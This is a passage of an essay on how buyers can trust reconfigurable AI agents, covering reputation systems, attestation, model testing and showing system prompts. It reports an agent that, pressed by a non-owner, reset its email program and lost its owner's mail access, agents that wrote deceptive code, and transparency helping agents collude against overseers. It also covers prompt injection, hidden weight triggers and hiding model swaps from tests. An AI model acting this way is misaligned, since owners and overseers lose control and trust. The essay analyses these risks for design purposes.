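- The built-in summary should use a median or trimmed mean and cap how much one reviewer can contribute.
- Each rating should refer to a payment or completed task that others can verify.
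- Ratings with more influence should cost more to post, for example through a stake that the reviewer loses after a successful dispute.
- The system should treat wallets with a common funder as one reviewer by default, and should stop owners from rating their agents through wallets they have funded.

Requiring a payment is probably the most useful change, although fake sales would still cost an operator only the fees. An operator could also hide the connection between its wallets by funding them gradually through an exchange. Even if all six changes worked perfectly, DataTidy's customers wouldn't learn from them that the model changed on Monday.

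### Attestation by hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. When the program loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of it. The buyer sends a random number, and the chip signs that number and the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The buyer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. The random number stops the seller from replaying an old answer.

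A fingerprint can verify a configuration only if it covers the model's weights, the prompt and the orchestration software. Many existing systems cover much less. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) notes that SPIFFE, an industry standard for identifying programs in the cloud, attests which machine or container is running but not which model weights are in use.

The program can also create a signing key inside the sealed area and have the chip include it in the attestation. Replies signed with that key must have come from the attested software, so the operator can't switch models between messages. This also prevents DataTidy from forwarding its configuration check to another seller.

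When Zhu and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, the protected mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 10 percent. Security is a bigger concern than speed, because the likely attacker is the operator, who may have the machine in its own office. In October 2025 researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, in which they connected less than $1,000 worth of equipment to a server's memory and extracted keys used to sign attestations. An operator with such a key could sign false fingerprints. Renting the machine from a large cloud company reduces this risk because the operator never touches the hardware, but the buyer then has to trust the cloud company.

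Most operators also don't have the model's weights, because they call a model that the developer hosts. DataTidy can attest its own prompt and software, but only the developer can attest the model.

### Attestation by cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Unlike a hardware attestation, it doesn't depend on a chip staying secure. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype identity system that uses these proofs. Its agent identifier combines a fingerprint of the program, a fingerprint of its settings, an identifier for the owner and a readable name. The owner registers these on a blockchain. The agent then proves to a counterparty that its current settings match the registered fingerprint, and that the registered program carried out each step of the conversation. Each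 new proof also checks the one before it, so nobody can reorder or replace earlier steps.

If the prompt is part of the program or settings, changing it means the agent no longer matches its registered fingerprint. The operator then has to record a public, dated update, and the blockchain fees for this are about a quarter of those for registering an agent. Customers would get the reliable change log they need to discount old ratings sensibly.

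The proofs take much longer to produce than to check. On a laptop-class machine, proving the settings took 31 seconds and proving each turn of conversation took about 38 to 40 seconds. At that rate, an agent would need more than an hour to prove a 100-turn negotiation, though it could use faster machines or produce the proof afterwards if there were a dispute. A counterparty could check the whole chain after three turns in 93 milliseconds.

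The proof doesn't cover the language model. If the agent calls a hosted model, the system proves that the reply came from a server with the right certificate, such as OpenAI's. It can't show which model that server ran, so an unannounced update by the developer would pass every check. Proving the model's own calculation is possible but takes a lot of computation. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their method took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. For a hosted model, the developer would have to produce the proof, because nobody else has the weights.

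Lin and colleagues also want to prove that the registered owner is the person operating the agent. The software converts the operator's face into 128 numbers, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{capture}}$, and proves that they are close enough to the stored numbers $\mathbf{v}_{\text{stored}}$:

$$\frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{capture}} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\text{stored}}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{capture}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{stored}}\rVert} \geq \tau$$

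where $\tau$ is the required similarity. But the prover supplies both sets of numbers. A thief who had the agent's files could submit the stored numbers twice and get a perfect match without ever facing a camera. To prevent this, the camera itself would have to sign its images, so the system would again depend on trusted hardware.

### Testing which model is answering

A buyer without any attestation can still look for differences in how a model answers. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced model equality testing, which checks whether an online service gives the same distribution of replies as the model it claims to run. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy, and then calculates

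$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the trusted copy, $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the service, and $k$ measures how alike two replies are, for example by counting the positions where their characters match. If replies from the two sources resemble each other as much as replies from the same source do, the result is close to zero. To find out how large it could get by chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates the result each time.

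With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test detected a median of 77 percent of the altered models the researchers tried. They then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's released weights. A difference doesn't prove fraud, because the provider may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in setting it up.

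A single test leaves considerable doubt about whether a service has changed its model. Suppose 10 percent of services have changed their model, and the test catches 77 percent of changes but raises a false alarm for 5 percent of unchanged services. A single test would miss nearly a quarter of the changed services, and after an alarm the probability of a real change would be about 63 percent. After two alarms from independent tests, it would be about 96 percent.

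Dishonest providers can make detection much harder. In a 2025 study of model substitution, Will Cai and colleagues found that tests based only on text struggled when a provider used a lightly compressed model or substituted another model for a random share of queries. The formula shows why partial substitution is hard to detect. If a provider uses the cheaper model for a tenth of its queries, the expected value of $\text{MMD}^2$ falls to a hundredth of its value under full substitution, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many replies. A provider that can recognise the test prompts can avoid detection by sending them to the model it claims to offer.

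DataTidy's customers see only the finished agent, whose prompt and tools affect every reply, so they can't compare it with a bare copy of the model. They could repeat the same questions every month and look for changes caused by a new prompt or model. Ramil and colleagues propose something similar, a "behavioural fingerprint" that tracks an agent's measured performance over time. Such a test would also detect many harmless edits, and it wouldn't show whether the agent had become less honest. An operator who used a careful configuration for small orders and a different one for large orders would pass if the test questions looked like small orders.

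### What arrives after the check

Even a perfect attestation describes only the software and settings it covers. The agent then reads messages, web pages and files that nobody has checked, and any of these can change what it does. DataTidy's attestation would still be accurate if the agent later read a document containing hidden instructions to send customers' files elsewhere and obeyed them.

Something similar happened in Shapira and colleagues' two-week trial, in which twenty researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software behind the Matplotlib incident. One researcher asked an agent named Ash, which she didn't own, to keep a password secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but after she pressed it and approved a drastic alternative, it reset its local email program and lost access to its owner's mail setup.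 No one had to replace Ash's model or edit its prompt for this to happen.

OpenClaw agents can edit their own instruction files, so an attestation that covers those files can be out of date within minutes. Leaving the files out would omit some of the agent's most important instructions. One solution is to attest the starting files and then keep a signed log of every later change, much as Binding Agent ID links each step to the one before. An investigator could then identify the message that caused the agent to misbehave, which would help with the dispute, but only after the buyer had lost its files or money.

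### Proving accountability without revealing the owner

Better identification of agents exposes more about the people behind them. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could follow an agent from service to service and build a profile of its owner. Services could do some of this themselves by comparing identifiers. Chan and colleagues compare the risk to tracking cookies, and add that advertisers or political campaigns could use what they learn to influence a particular person's agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) mentions that attackers could target particular agents and their users. A public blockchain makes the problem worse because anyone can read an agent's history and its owner can't erase it.

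South and colleagues discuss making tracking harder by giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user. This also prevents customers from combining their experiences. If DataTidy appeared under a new pseudonym to every buyer, its 500 ratings would look like 500 sellers with one rating each. A reputation system needs pseudonyms that stay the same throughout a market, such as the one-per-person pseudonyms discussed earlier.

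A credential can let an agent's owner prove only the facts a buyer needs. A bank or registry checks the owner's documents and issues a signed credential. The owner's software can then prove a single statement from it, such as "a registered company owns this agent", without disclosing the company's name. In Lin and colleagues' system, owners register with a zero-knowledge proof that an approved institution has verified them.

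Such a proof shows the buyer that the owner exists, but the buyer can't sue an anonymous company. If DataTidy keeps the 50,000 dollars, someone has to be able to link its pseudonym to a name. As with the A-corp registry, the institution that checked the documents could keep a record of that link and disclose it only to investigators. Honest owners would have to trust the institution to resist hackers and improper government demands. Buyers would have to trust it too, since a careless or bribed institution could certify an owner that doesn't exist. Buyers would be better protected if the institution also held a stake from the owner and could pay compensation from it, because they might then get their money back without learning the owner's name.

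## Should agents show their system prompts to counterparties?

An attestation can prove that DataTidy is running a configuration with a particular fingerprint, but the buyer can't tell from the fingerprint what that configuration will do. DataTidy could show the buyer its system prompt. Anyone who read the prompt would see, for example, a rule that applied only to orders above $10,000, which no number of small orders would reveal.

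Buyers use an agent's record to infer traits they can't see, and a readable system prompt would show them some of those traits directly. They could then trust a good agent on its first day instead of giving it worse terms until it had built a record. An operator that changed the agent would only have to show the new prompt.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) works out an extreme version of this idea. Two players play a prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose the payoffs are those in Friedman and Resnick's market, where two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. Each player submits a program that can read the other program before choosing a move. One possible program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

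If both players submit this program, each gets 1. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 0, so neither gains by changing. They cooperate even though they have no history and will never meet again. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect, so readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. Each program checks the others' texts, plays its assigned part if they all match, and punishes any player whose text differs. If a buyer would pay up to 100 and a seller would accept as little as 60, the programs could sustain any price in between.

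Matching exact text is fragile, because one extra space makes two programs defect when they would otherwise have cooperated. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that run each other instead, so that programs that act the same are treated the same. If each program always ran the other, they would never finish. To avoid this, a program could cooperate outright 5 percent of the time, and otherwise run its opponent and copy the result. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations takes 20 steps on average and always ends in cooperation.

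*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses another kind of program, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem of logic implies that two copies of this program cooperate, provided they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for the other.

A system prompt's effect depends on the model that reads it, so it isn't a program in this sense. But a language model can judge what prose implies and can usually recognise the same policy in different words.

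### A tournament of written strategies

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested how well this works. One player, the dictator, has 60 units of money and either splits them equally with the recipient or takes everything. Each player's strategy is a short document. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided which choice the dictator's strategy implied. Each of nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

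Glass assumed that extra money is worth less the more a player has, and scored an amount $v$ as $\ln(1+v)$. Receiving 30 is therefore worth 3.43, and receiving 60 is worth 4.11. A dictator who shares loses only 0.68, while the recipient gains 3.43, so a player gains overall by sharing with up to five players in order to receive from one more.

| Strategy | Shares with | Number it shares with | Number that share with it | Score |
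|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators who aren't "overly generous" to others | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Strategies that reciprocate cooperation | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
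| Universalizability | Strategies whose copies would share with one another | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Strategies that respond to whom they face | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | No one | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

All seven strategies with conditions beat the two without. For every strategy below the top three, another did at least as well against each opponent and better against at least one. Mirror and the coalition earned almost the same score in very different ways. The coalition took everything from six of the nine strategies.

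Full visibility didn't always produce cooperation, even between strategies that reward cooperators and punish Selfish. The coalition and Chivalry both do this, but they took from each other because the coalition punishes strategies that are too generous, and Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from the generous.

The ranking also depends on how Glass values money. If I rescore the same 81 decisions in plain money, the coalition gets 660, Chivalry 600 and Selfish 570, ahead of Mirror and Conditional cooperator with 540 each. Splitting a pot of cash creates no value, so taking the cash scores well. A sale usually creates value, so it is closer to Glass's version, but how close depends on the sale.

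Two other models judged the same strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decision in 79 of 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 agreed in 78. A safety filter wrongly blocked eight of Fable's cases, so another model decided those. The five disagreements were all about borderline labels, such as whether Intelligence's rule counts as reciprocal cooperation. An agent could lose 3.43 from such a misreading, so operators would have good reason to write prompts that are hard to misunderstand.

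Some cases have no single correct reading. When Mirror meets Mirror, "both share" and "both take" fit the text equally well. The judge chose "both share", which Glass attributes to the strategy's apparent intention. A more suspicious judge could have chosen "both take".

Most importantly, the judge applied each document faithfully. The tournament therefore shows what agents could gain from readable strategies if the text were genuine and the agents always followed it.

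### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested models on code instead of prose. They asked 12 models to read 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 percent of the time. It scored 88.0 percent after the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84.2 percent after they replaced all the names inside the code with random strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

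That accuracy would be useful to a buyer. In an earlier example, 20 percent of operators delivered every small order but failed to deliver a large one, and a buyer couldn't identify them even from 500 good ratings. If a reader judged 88 percent of good and bad prompts correctly, a favourable reading would lower the chance of facing such an operator from 20 to about 3 percent. But the programs in this test weren't written to fool anyone, and a thief would word a prompt carefully.

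Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each of ten runs had ten stages. At each stage, two agents submitted programs that played ten rounds, and they could read each other's previous program before writing a new one. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player gets 1 point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when its opponent takes one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their payoff.

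All three kinds of agent generally did best against the cooperative agents. Opponents exploited the cooperative agents somewhat, but the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents overall. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the tactics in their opponent's previous program. GPT-4o, which classified the programs, found that only the deceptive agents often wrote code that seemed designed to mislead its reader. So agents may start to write prompts for show once they know that others will read them.

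The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could become the whole population. These agents met repeatedly, which encourages cooperation by itself, so the results don't isolate the benefit of reading code. After the first stage, the programs also relied less on reading their opponent's code and more on how the opponent had played.

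### False prompts and unpredictable ones

DataTidy could show one prompt and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this possibility can remove the whole benefit of showing prompts. If each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to its opponent but makes any move the player chooses, the possible outcomes in equilibria without random choices are exactly those of the original game, in which nobody reads anything. In a single prisoner's dilemma, this means that everyone defects.

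Attestation can verify that the displayed prompt is the one the agent is running, and it may not have to be perfect. In another experiment, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information eight simple programs received about their opponents, from 0 for nothing to 1 for the opponent's exact identity. Some programs cooperated only if the probability of facing a suitable partner was at least 80 percent. In one version, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome for these programs at an information level of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds wouldn't apply to commercial agents, but partial verification could be enough for a buyer who doesn't require certainty.

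Even without attestation, DataTidy could sign the prompt it shows. If the agent later did something the prompt forbids, the buyer would have written evidence for a marketplace or court. This helps most when DataTidy has a stake to lose.

A genuine prompt can still mislead a reader, since some models cooperated more when told to be selfish. Buyers should test a prompt as well as read it. If DataTidy also named its model and tools, a buyer could run the same configuration on sample orders. Reading the prompt would help the buyer choose those samples. For example, if the prompt had a rule about orders above $10,000, the buyer could try an order for $10,001. Neither reading the prompt nor running a limited set of tests would reliably uncover a trigger hidden in the model's weights.

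### Showing a spending limit

Suppose a purchasing agent's prompt sets a maximum price of 100 for a dataset, and the seller's prompt sets a minimum of 60. A sale creates a gain of 40 for them to divide. If neither knows the other's limit and they bargain equally well, they might agree on 80 and gain 20 each. If the seller reads the buyer's prompt but hides its own, it can demand 99 and gain 39, which leaves the buyer with 1. If both show their prompts, neither has this advantage and they may settle on 80 again.

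But hiding limits can also prevent good deals. Imagine a seller that names one take-it-or-leave-it price and knows only that buyers' limits are spread evenly between 60 and 120. At price $p$, its expected gain is

$$(p-60)\times\frac{120-p}{60}$$

which is highest at 90. Buyers with limits between 60 and 90 then walk away from a sale that could have benefited both sides.

| What buyers prove to the seller | Price | Sales completed | Seller's average gain | Buyers' average gain |
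|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 50% | 15 | 7.5 |
| Their exact limit | That limit | 100% | 30 | 0 |
| That their limit is below 90, if it is | 75 with proof, 90 without | 75% | 18.8 | 9.4 |

Full disclosure produces the largest total gain, but the seller gets all of it. Both sides do better with the partial proof than with secrecy. A buyer with a limit of 100 still pays 90, while buyers with limits between 75 and 90 can now buy. Nageeb Ali, Greg Lewis and Shoshana Vasserman analysed this kind of effect in a 2023 paper on personalised pricing.

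This calculation assumes that a buyer's limit is the most the buyer would really pay, but an operator can write any limit it likes. If the prompt said "never pay more than 61" and the seller knew that nobody could override it, the seller would do better to accept 61 than to lose the sale. Disclosure would then favour the buyer. The seller's operator could respond by setting a minimum of 99, and the two agents would never agree. Once operators expect others to read their prompts, the limits they write may be poor evidence of what they would really accept.

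An operator can avoid most of this by keeping the limit out of the prompt. The payment software could reject any price above 100, and the agent could then show its standing instructions without revealing its budget.

### Secrets, manipulation and collusion

A system prompt can take months to write, and a competitor who reads it can copy it. It may also contain a customer's name, medical details or passwords. Operators can store private data elsewhere, but the instructions themselves may be what makes the agent valuable. Secrecy isn't very reliable, though, because people have often coaxed chatbots into revealing their prompts. So an operator shouldn't put anything in a prompt that would be disastrous if it leaked.

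Counterparties can also exploit a prompt they have read. If a shop's prompt tells its agent to approve refunds whenever a customer mentions a safety problem, customers will start mentioning safety problems to get refunds. A counterparty with the whole prompt could try thousands of messages on its own copy of the agent and send only the one that worked best. An honest buyer needs the same access to test the agent properly. The shop could reduce the danger by requiring evidence for each refund, but thousands of attempts will expose a weakness in all but a few prompts.

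The party that discloses can manipulate too, even without lying. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives a two-player example in which the player who moves first chooses the branch with the best guaranteed payoff. The second player truthfully commits to what it would do on one branch. This raises the first player's guaranteed payoff there, so the first player switches to that branch, and the second player gets 3 instead of 2. An operator that shows only selected lines of a prompt could steer its customers similarly. A displayed prompt could also contain instructions aimed at a customer's agent, so having a separate program read the prompt and return only a verdict would be safer.

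Cooperation between agents can hurt everyone else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* discusses sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. Suppose two sellers can each supply a service for 60, and customers will pay up to 100. If one cuts its price to 90, the other matches it automatically, so the first seller gains no customers and earns less on each sale. Both therefore keep the price at 100. Agents that could read each other's pricing rules could reach the same result without a public promise.

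The same problem arises when one agent has to check another's work. In the experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, cooperation represents two agents colluding against the people who oversee them, so the finding that transparency promotes cooperation suggests that it could also help agents collude. An operator could show its prompt only to customers, but a competitor can pose as a customer. A competition authority that could inspect the prompts might catch instructions to collude but miss collusion that no instruction mentions.

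### When silence counts as bad news

DataTidy could avoid the risks of disclosure by refusing to show its prompt, but buyers might reasonably ask what it is hiding. The unravelling argument, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made in papers published in 1981, shows how this suspicion can force almost everyone to disclose.

Suppose buyers who could see every seller's prompt would value the sellers' services at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every seller hid its prompt, buyers would pay the average, 50. Sellers whose services are worth more than 50 would then show their prompts to get a higher price. The remaining services would be worth 25 on average, so sellers above 25 would show their prompts too. This continues until every seller has shown its prompt except the worst, which gains nothing by doing so.

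Voluntary disclosure requires proof to be cheap. If buyers pay 10 for a service with a hidden prompt, and proving what the prompt says costs the seller 10, a seller whose service is worth 20 earns 10 either way. Sellers whose service is worth less than 20 therefore stay silent.

Buyers also have to know that a silent seller could have provided proof. Suppose half of all sellers can't, perhaps because their hardware doesn't support attestation, and buyers can't tell which. If proof is free for the rest, buyers will pay about 41 for any service with a hidden prompt, so sellers whose services are worth less than that will stay silent. Unravelling would therefore work better if most agents used the same inexpensive proof system.

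Some buyers may trust an agent too readily when it doesn't show its system prompt. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, people weren't suspicious enough of those who withheld information. Language models may make the same mistake, since the agents that Tewolde and colleagues tested favoured partners with no history.

Unravelling can also fail when the other side would use the information against whoever disclosed it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where a party that learned the other's type would offer terms the other was barely willing to accept. Many outcomes are then possible, including some in which the party with private information is worse off than if it could prove nothing. A purchasing agent may therefore have an innocent reason to hide its spending limit, while a selling agent that won't show whether its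 instructions permit lying deserves more suspicion.

### Showing part of a prompt

It therefore makes sense to disclose properties that only a dishonest operator would want to hide. An auditor could read DataTidy's full prompt in confidence and publish a certificate that covers a few questions, such as whether the prompt tells the agent to lie or to treat large orders differently. The certificate would include the prompt's fingerprint, so it would lapse when the operator changed the prompt. But if DataTidy pays the auditor, the auditor may want to keep its client happy. The marketplace could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor.

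A cryptographic proof could replace the auditor for simple properties. DataTidy could prove that its prompt contains the sentence "Never invent a competing offer" without revealing anything else, though a later line in the prompt could cancel that sentence. Proving that the prompt contains no instruction to deceive would be much harder, because deception has no fixed wording. The instruction "Always give the other side a reason to move" led to a lie in the venue example, although it doesn't mention lying.

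A language model could read the private prompt inside a sealed area of a processor and judge its meaning. It would release only a yes or no and an attestation of which judge ran and which prompt it read. Glass's judges mostly agreed on short, clear documents, so this might work well for plain prompts. An operator could still rewrite a deceptive prompt until it passed, so the marketplace would have to limit the number of attempts, keep the judge's exact version secret, or require tests of the whole agent too.

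*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers agents that reveal private information only to agents that have made a suitable commitment. It illustrates the risk of disclosure with two countries close to war. One has a strong army and could avoid the war by letting inspectors see it. But the inspectors would also learn where the country is vulnerable, and the other side could attack there. The country may therefore refuse the inspection and end up at war.

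In Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution, each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices before it reveals anything. If all of them have committed to the agreed plan, they reveal their information and carry out the plan. If one hasn't, the others withhold their information from it and punish it. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome that leaves each player, given what it knows, at least as well off as under that punishment. These outcomes include all the efficient ones.

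In the dataset sale, both agents could agree, before revealing their limits, to trade at the midpoint. The buyer would then reveal 100 and the seller 60, and they would trade at 80. The seller couldn't use the buyer's limit to demand 99, because the pricing rule would already be fixed.

However, conditional disclosure only works if the revealed limits are real. Di Giovanni and Clifton assume that nobody can disclose false information, but attestation can only guarantee that a limit of 100 appears in the buyer's prompt, not that the operator wouldn't pay more. A buyer's operator that expected the midpoint rule could write 70 instead of 100 and pay 65. If the seller's operator also raised its minimum from 60 to 75, there would be no deal. Conditional disclosure is therefore better suited to facts that the operator can't easily invent, such as test results or the instructions an agent runs on,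 than to prices.

I think most agents should give counterparties certified answers to a few standard questions and make the full prompt available to an investigator after a dispute. An agent that gives public information and doesn't negotiate could show its whole prompt with less risk.

### What developers publish and what the law requires

A few developers publish system prompts for their own chatbots. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since August 2024. These prompts don't apply when another company builds an agent on Claude, because that company writes its own. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave, but not a complete and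 current set of ChatGPT's system prompts.

Publishing system prompts this way lets outsiders spot strange instructions and compare versions over time, but they still have to trust that the published text is what runs. The practice is also mainly limited to general assistants run by their developers. Operators of agents that buy, sell or negotiate seem to have little reason to adopt it.

No major law appears to require operators to show a system prompt to every counterparty. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has generally required that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system. That duty protects people, so it doesn't clearly help a purchasing agent that deals with another agent. A California law in force since 2019 bans using a bot to mislead people about whether it is artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator can comply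 by disclosing that it is using a bot.

Some laws go further in particular situations. New York requires many businesses to tell consumers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. In the EU, people subject to certain important automated decisions, such as a refusal of credit, can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this means an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. If a company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

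The US government has also asked for more disclosure as a customer. A July 2025 executive order on ideological bias in AI models bought by federal agencies lets vendors meet a transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. That informs the agency buying the model, but not the people and agents it deals with.

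## Does reconfigurability make reputation the wrong tool?

Re-tests, attestation and certified prompts would make an agent's record more reliable, but each costs money and leaves gaps. Hu and colleagues argue that this effort is misplaced because rating and punishing language-model agents after the fact can't work. They think people should instead set limits on agents in advance and watch what they do.

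### The case against reputation

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that they consider necessary for reputation to work, and four features of agents that undermine them.

| Condition | What it requires | Features that undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party is still there next time | Changeable parts, easy replacement |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Changeable parts, easy replacement |
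| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Changeable parts, switchable persona |
| Iteration | The same parties deal repeatedly | Changeable parts, switchable persona |
| Observability | Others can see the conduct or get reliable reports of it | Changeable parts, switchable persona |
| Memory | The rated party and the community both remember | Detachable memory, easy replacement |
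| Sanction sensitivity | The rated party experiences a bad reputation as costly | Detachable memory, easy replacement |
| Social learning | Others behave better after seeing someone punished | Detachable memory, easy replacement |

An agent's persona can shift even if nobody switches it. In some research, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster. A model's weights don't change while it is in use, so any lesson from a punishment exists only as text that the operator can delete. If someone writes into an agent's context that it has been to jail, the agent may produce convincing remorse, but the remorse disappears when the context resets. If a marketplace shuts down a misbehaving agent, the agent's operator can start an identical one in seconds.

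Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has distinct identity states with gaps in memory between them. The score belongs to one name, but the state that uses it may not be the one that earned it. Courts have never settled whether to hold each state or the whole person responsible. The comparison leaves out the operator. An agent usually has someone who decides when it changes and collects the profits, while a patient has no such outside party.

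The most worrying claim against reputation is that ratings can make buyers worse off than having no information. A purchasing agent that would risk $500 on an unknown seller might prepay $50,000 to one with 500 good ratings, even if the seller earned those ratings under a configuration that no longer exists. A score can also shift blame away from the operator and make regulators think someone has the problem under control.

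They propose three replacements. The first is the scheme described earlier, which resets an agent's record when its configuration changes. The second continuously compares the agent's actions with a declared specification, and the third automatically restricts, isolates or shuts down an agent that departs from that specification. They present these as a direction for research and admit that dishonest operators would keep looking for ways around the monitors.

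### Does the agent have to feel the loss?

Hu and colleagues argue that deterrence collapses if punishment causes no internal change in the punished party, citing evidence that social exclusion activates a brain region implicated in physical pain. But the game theory behind reputation doesn't require pain. Levine and Fudenberg's theorem requires only a long-lived player that earns less after cheating and cares about future earnings, and an operator can be that player.

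Suppose an agent handles 1,000 deals a month and botches 3 percent of them, and each botched deal earns a bad rating that costs the operator 5 dollars in future profit. The operator loses 150 dollars a month. A more careful configuration that botches 1 percent would cut this loss to 50 dollars, so the operator should switch if it adds less than 100 dollars a month to running costs. The ratings give the operator this incentive even if the agent remembers and regrets nothing.

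Bad reviews of kettles work in the same way, by reducing the manufacturer's sales. Hu and colleagues reply that manufacturers are liable for defects and their products are physically stable, whereas agents change silently and may have no clear owner. Those differences are real, but they concern whether anyone can find the operator and how often the product changes, and they don't imply that the agent itself has to suffer for reputation to work.

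The operator does have to notice the bad ratings and be able to fix their cause. If it can do neither, buyers can still protect themselves by going elsewhere, which removes a bad agent from the market without improving it.

### Free names, missing owners and resets

Hu and colleagues describe Friedman and Resnick's theorem on free pseudonyms inconsistently. In one passage, they correctly say that no equilibrium does better than treating newcomers worse until they have built a record. In another, they say that cooperation collapses. The theorem shows that most cooperation survives if players stay long enough, although newcomers are worse off. Collapse is more plausible for agents that exist for a single job, which the theorem doesn't cover. Hu and colleagues also accept that large deposits could make mass-produced identities unprofitable, but they regard this as economic regulation that doesn't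 solve the problems of changing parts, personas and memory.

Hu and colleagues consider operator accountability a temporary solution because they expect ownerless agents to spread, but they don't estimate how many there are or how quickly their number is growing. Counting them would be hard because an agent with a hidden operator looks ownerless from outside, as the Matplotlib agent did at first. If one agent in a hundred has no operator, operator records could still work for the other 99, provided buyers can tell which agents have operators. Hu and colleagues call Arbel and colleagues' A-corp a constructive complement to their own argument, because the law might create a stable, accountable party at the operator's level.

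Their remedy also keeps a form of reputation, since a system can't reset a record it doesn't hold. Between changes, a verified configuration would collect ratings that describe exactly what the buyer is getting. Hu and colleagues could reply that this is only reputation as reliance, which concerns statistical regularities. They distinguish it from reputation as trust, which concerns a party's inner commitments and which they consider impossible for agents. But they say only that frequent changes degrade reputation as reliance.

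A buyer of database cleaning needs only the second kind, and the loss is a matter of degree. Occasional changes justify discounting old ratings but not abandoning them. The objection is much stronger against an operator who times the change to exploit a large order.

Hu and colleagues don't expect better models to solve the problem. Alignment training may make personas steadier, but operators could still swap an agent's parts or copy the agent. Models that kept learning after deployment might remember sanctions, but their behaviour would also keep changing.

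### Cooperation when names stay fixed

Some experiments test reputation among agents that can't change their names. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a reputation system called RepuNet for groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Each agent had a permanent name and persona. In the prisoner's dilemma, the personas described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic.

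After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner and another of how others probably saw it, each with a score from −1 to 1. It could gossip about the partner, and it decided whether to keep the partner as a contact. The researchers left these judgements to the model, with no scoring formula. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme and played an investment game in which a trustee could break a promise to share the proceeds.

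The table shows cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
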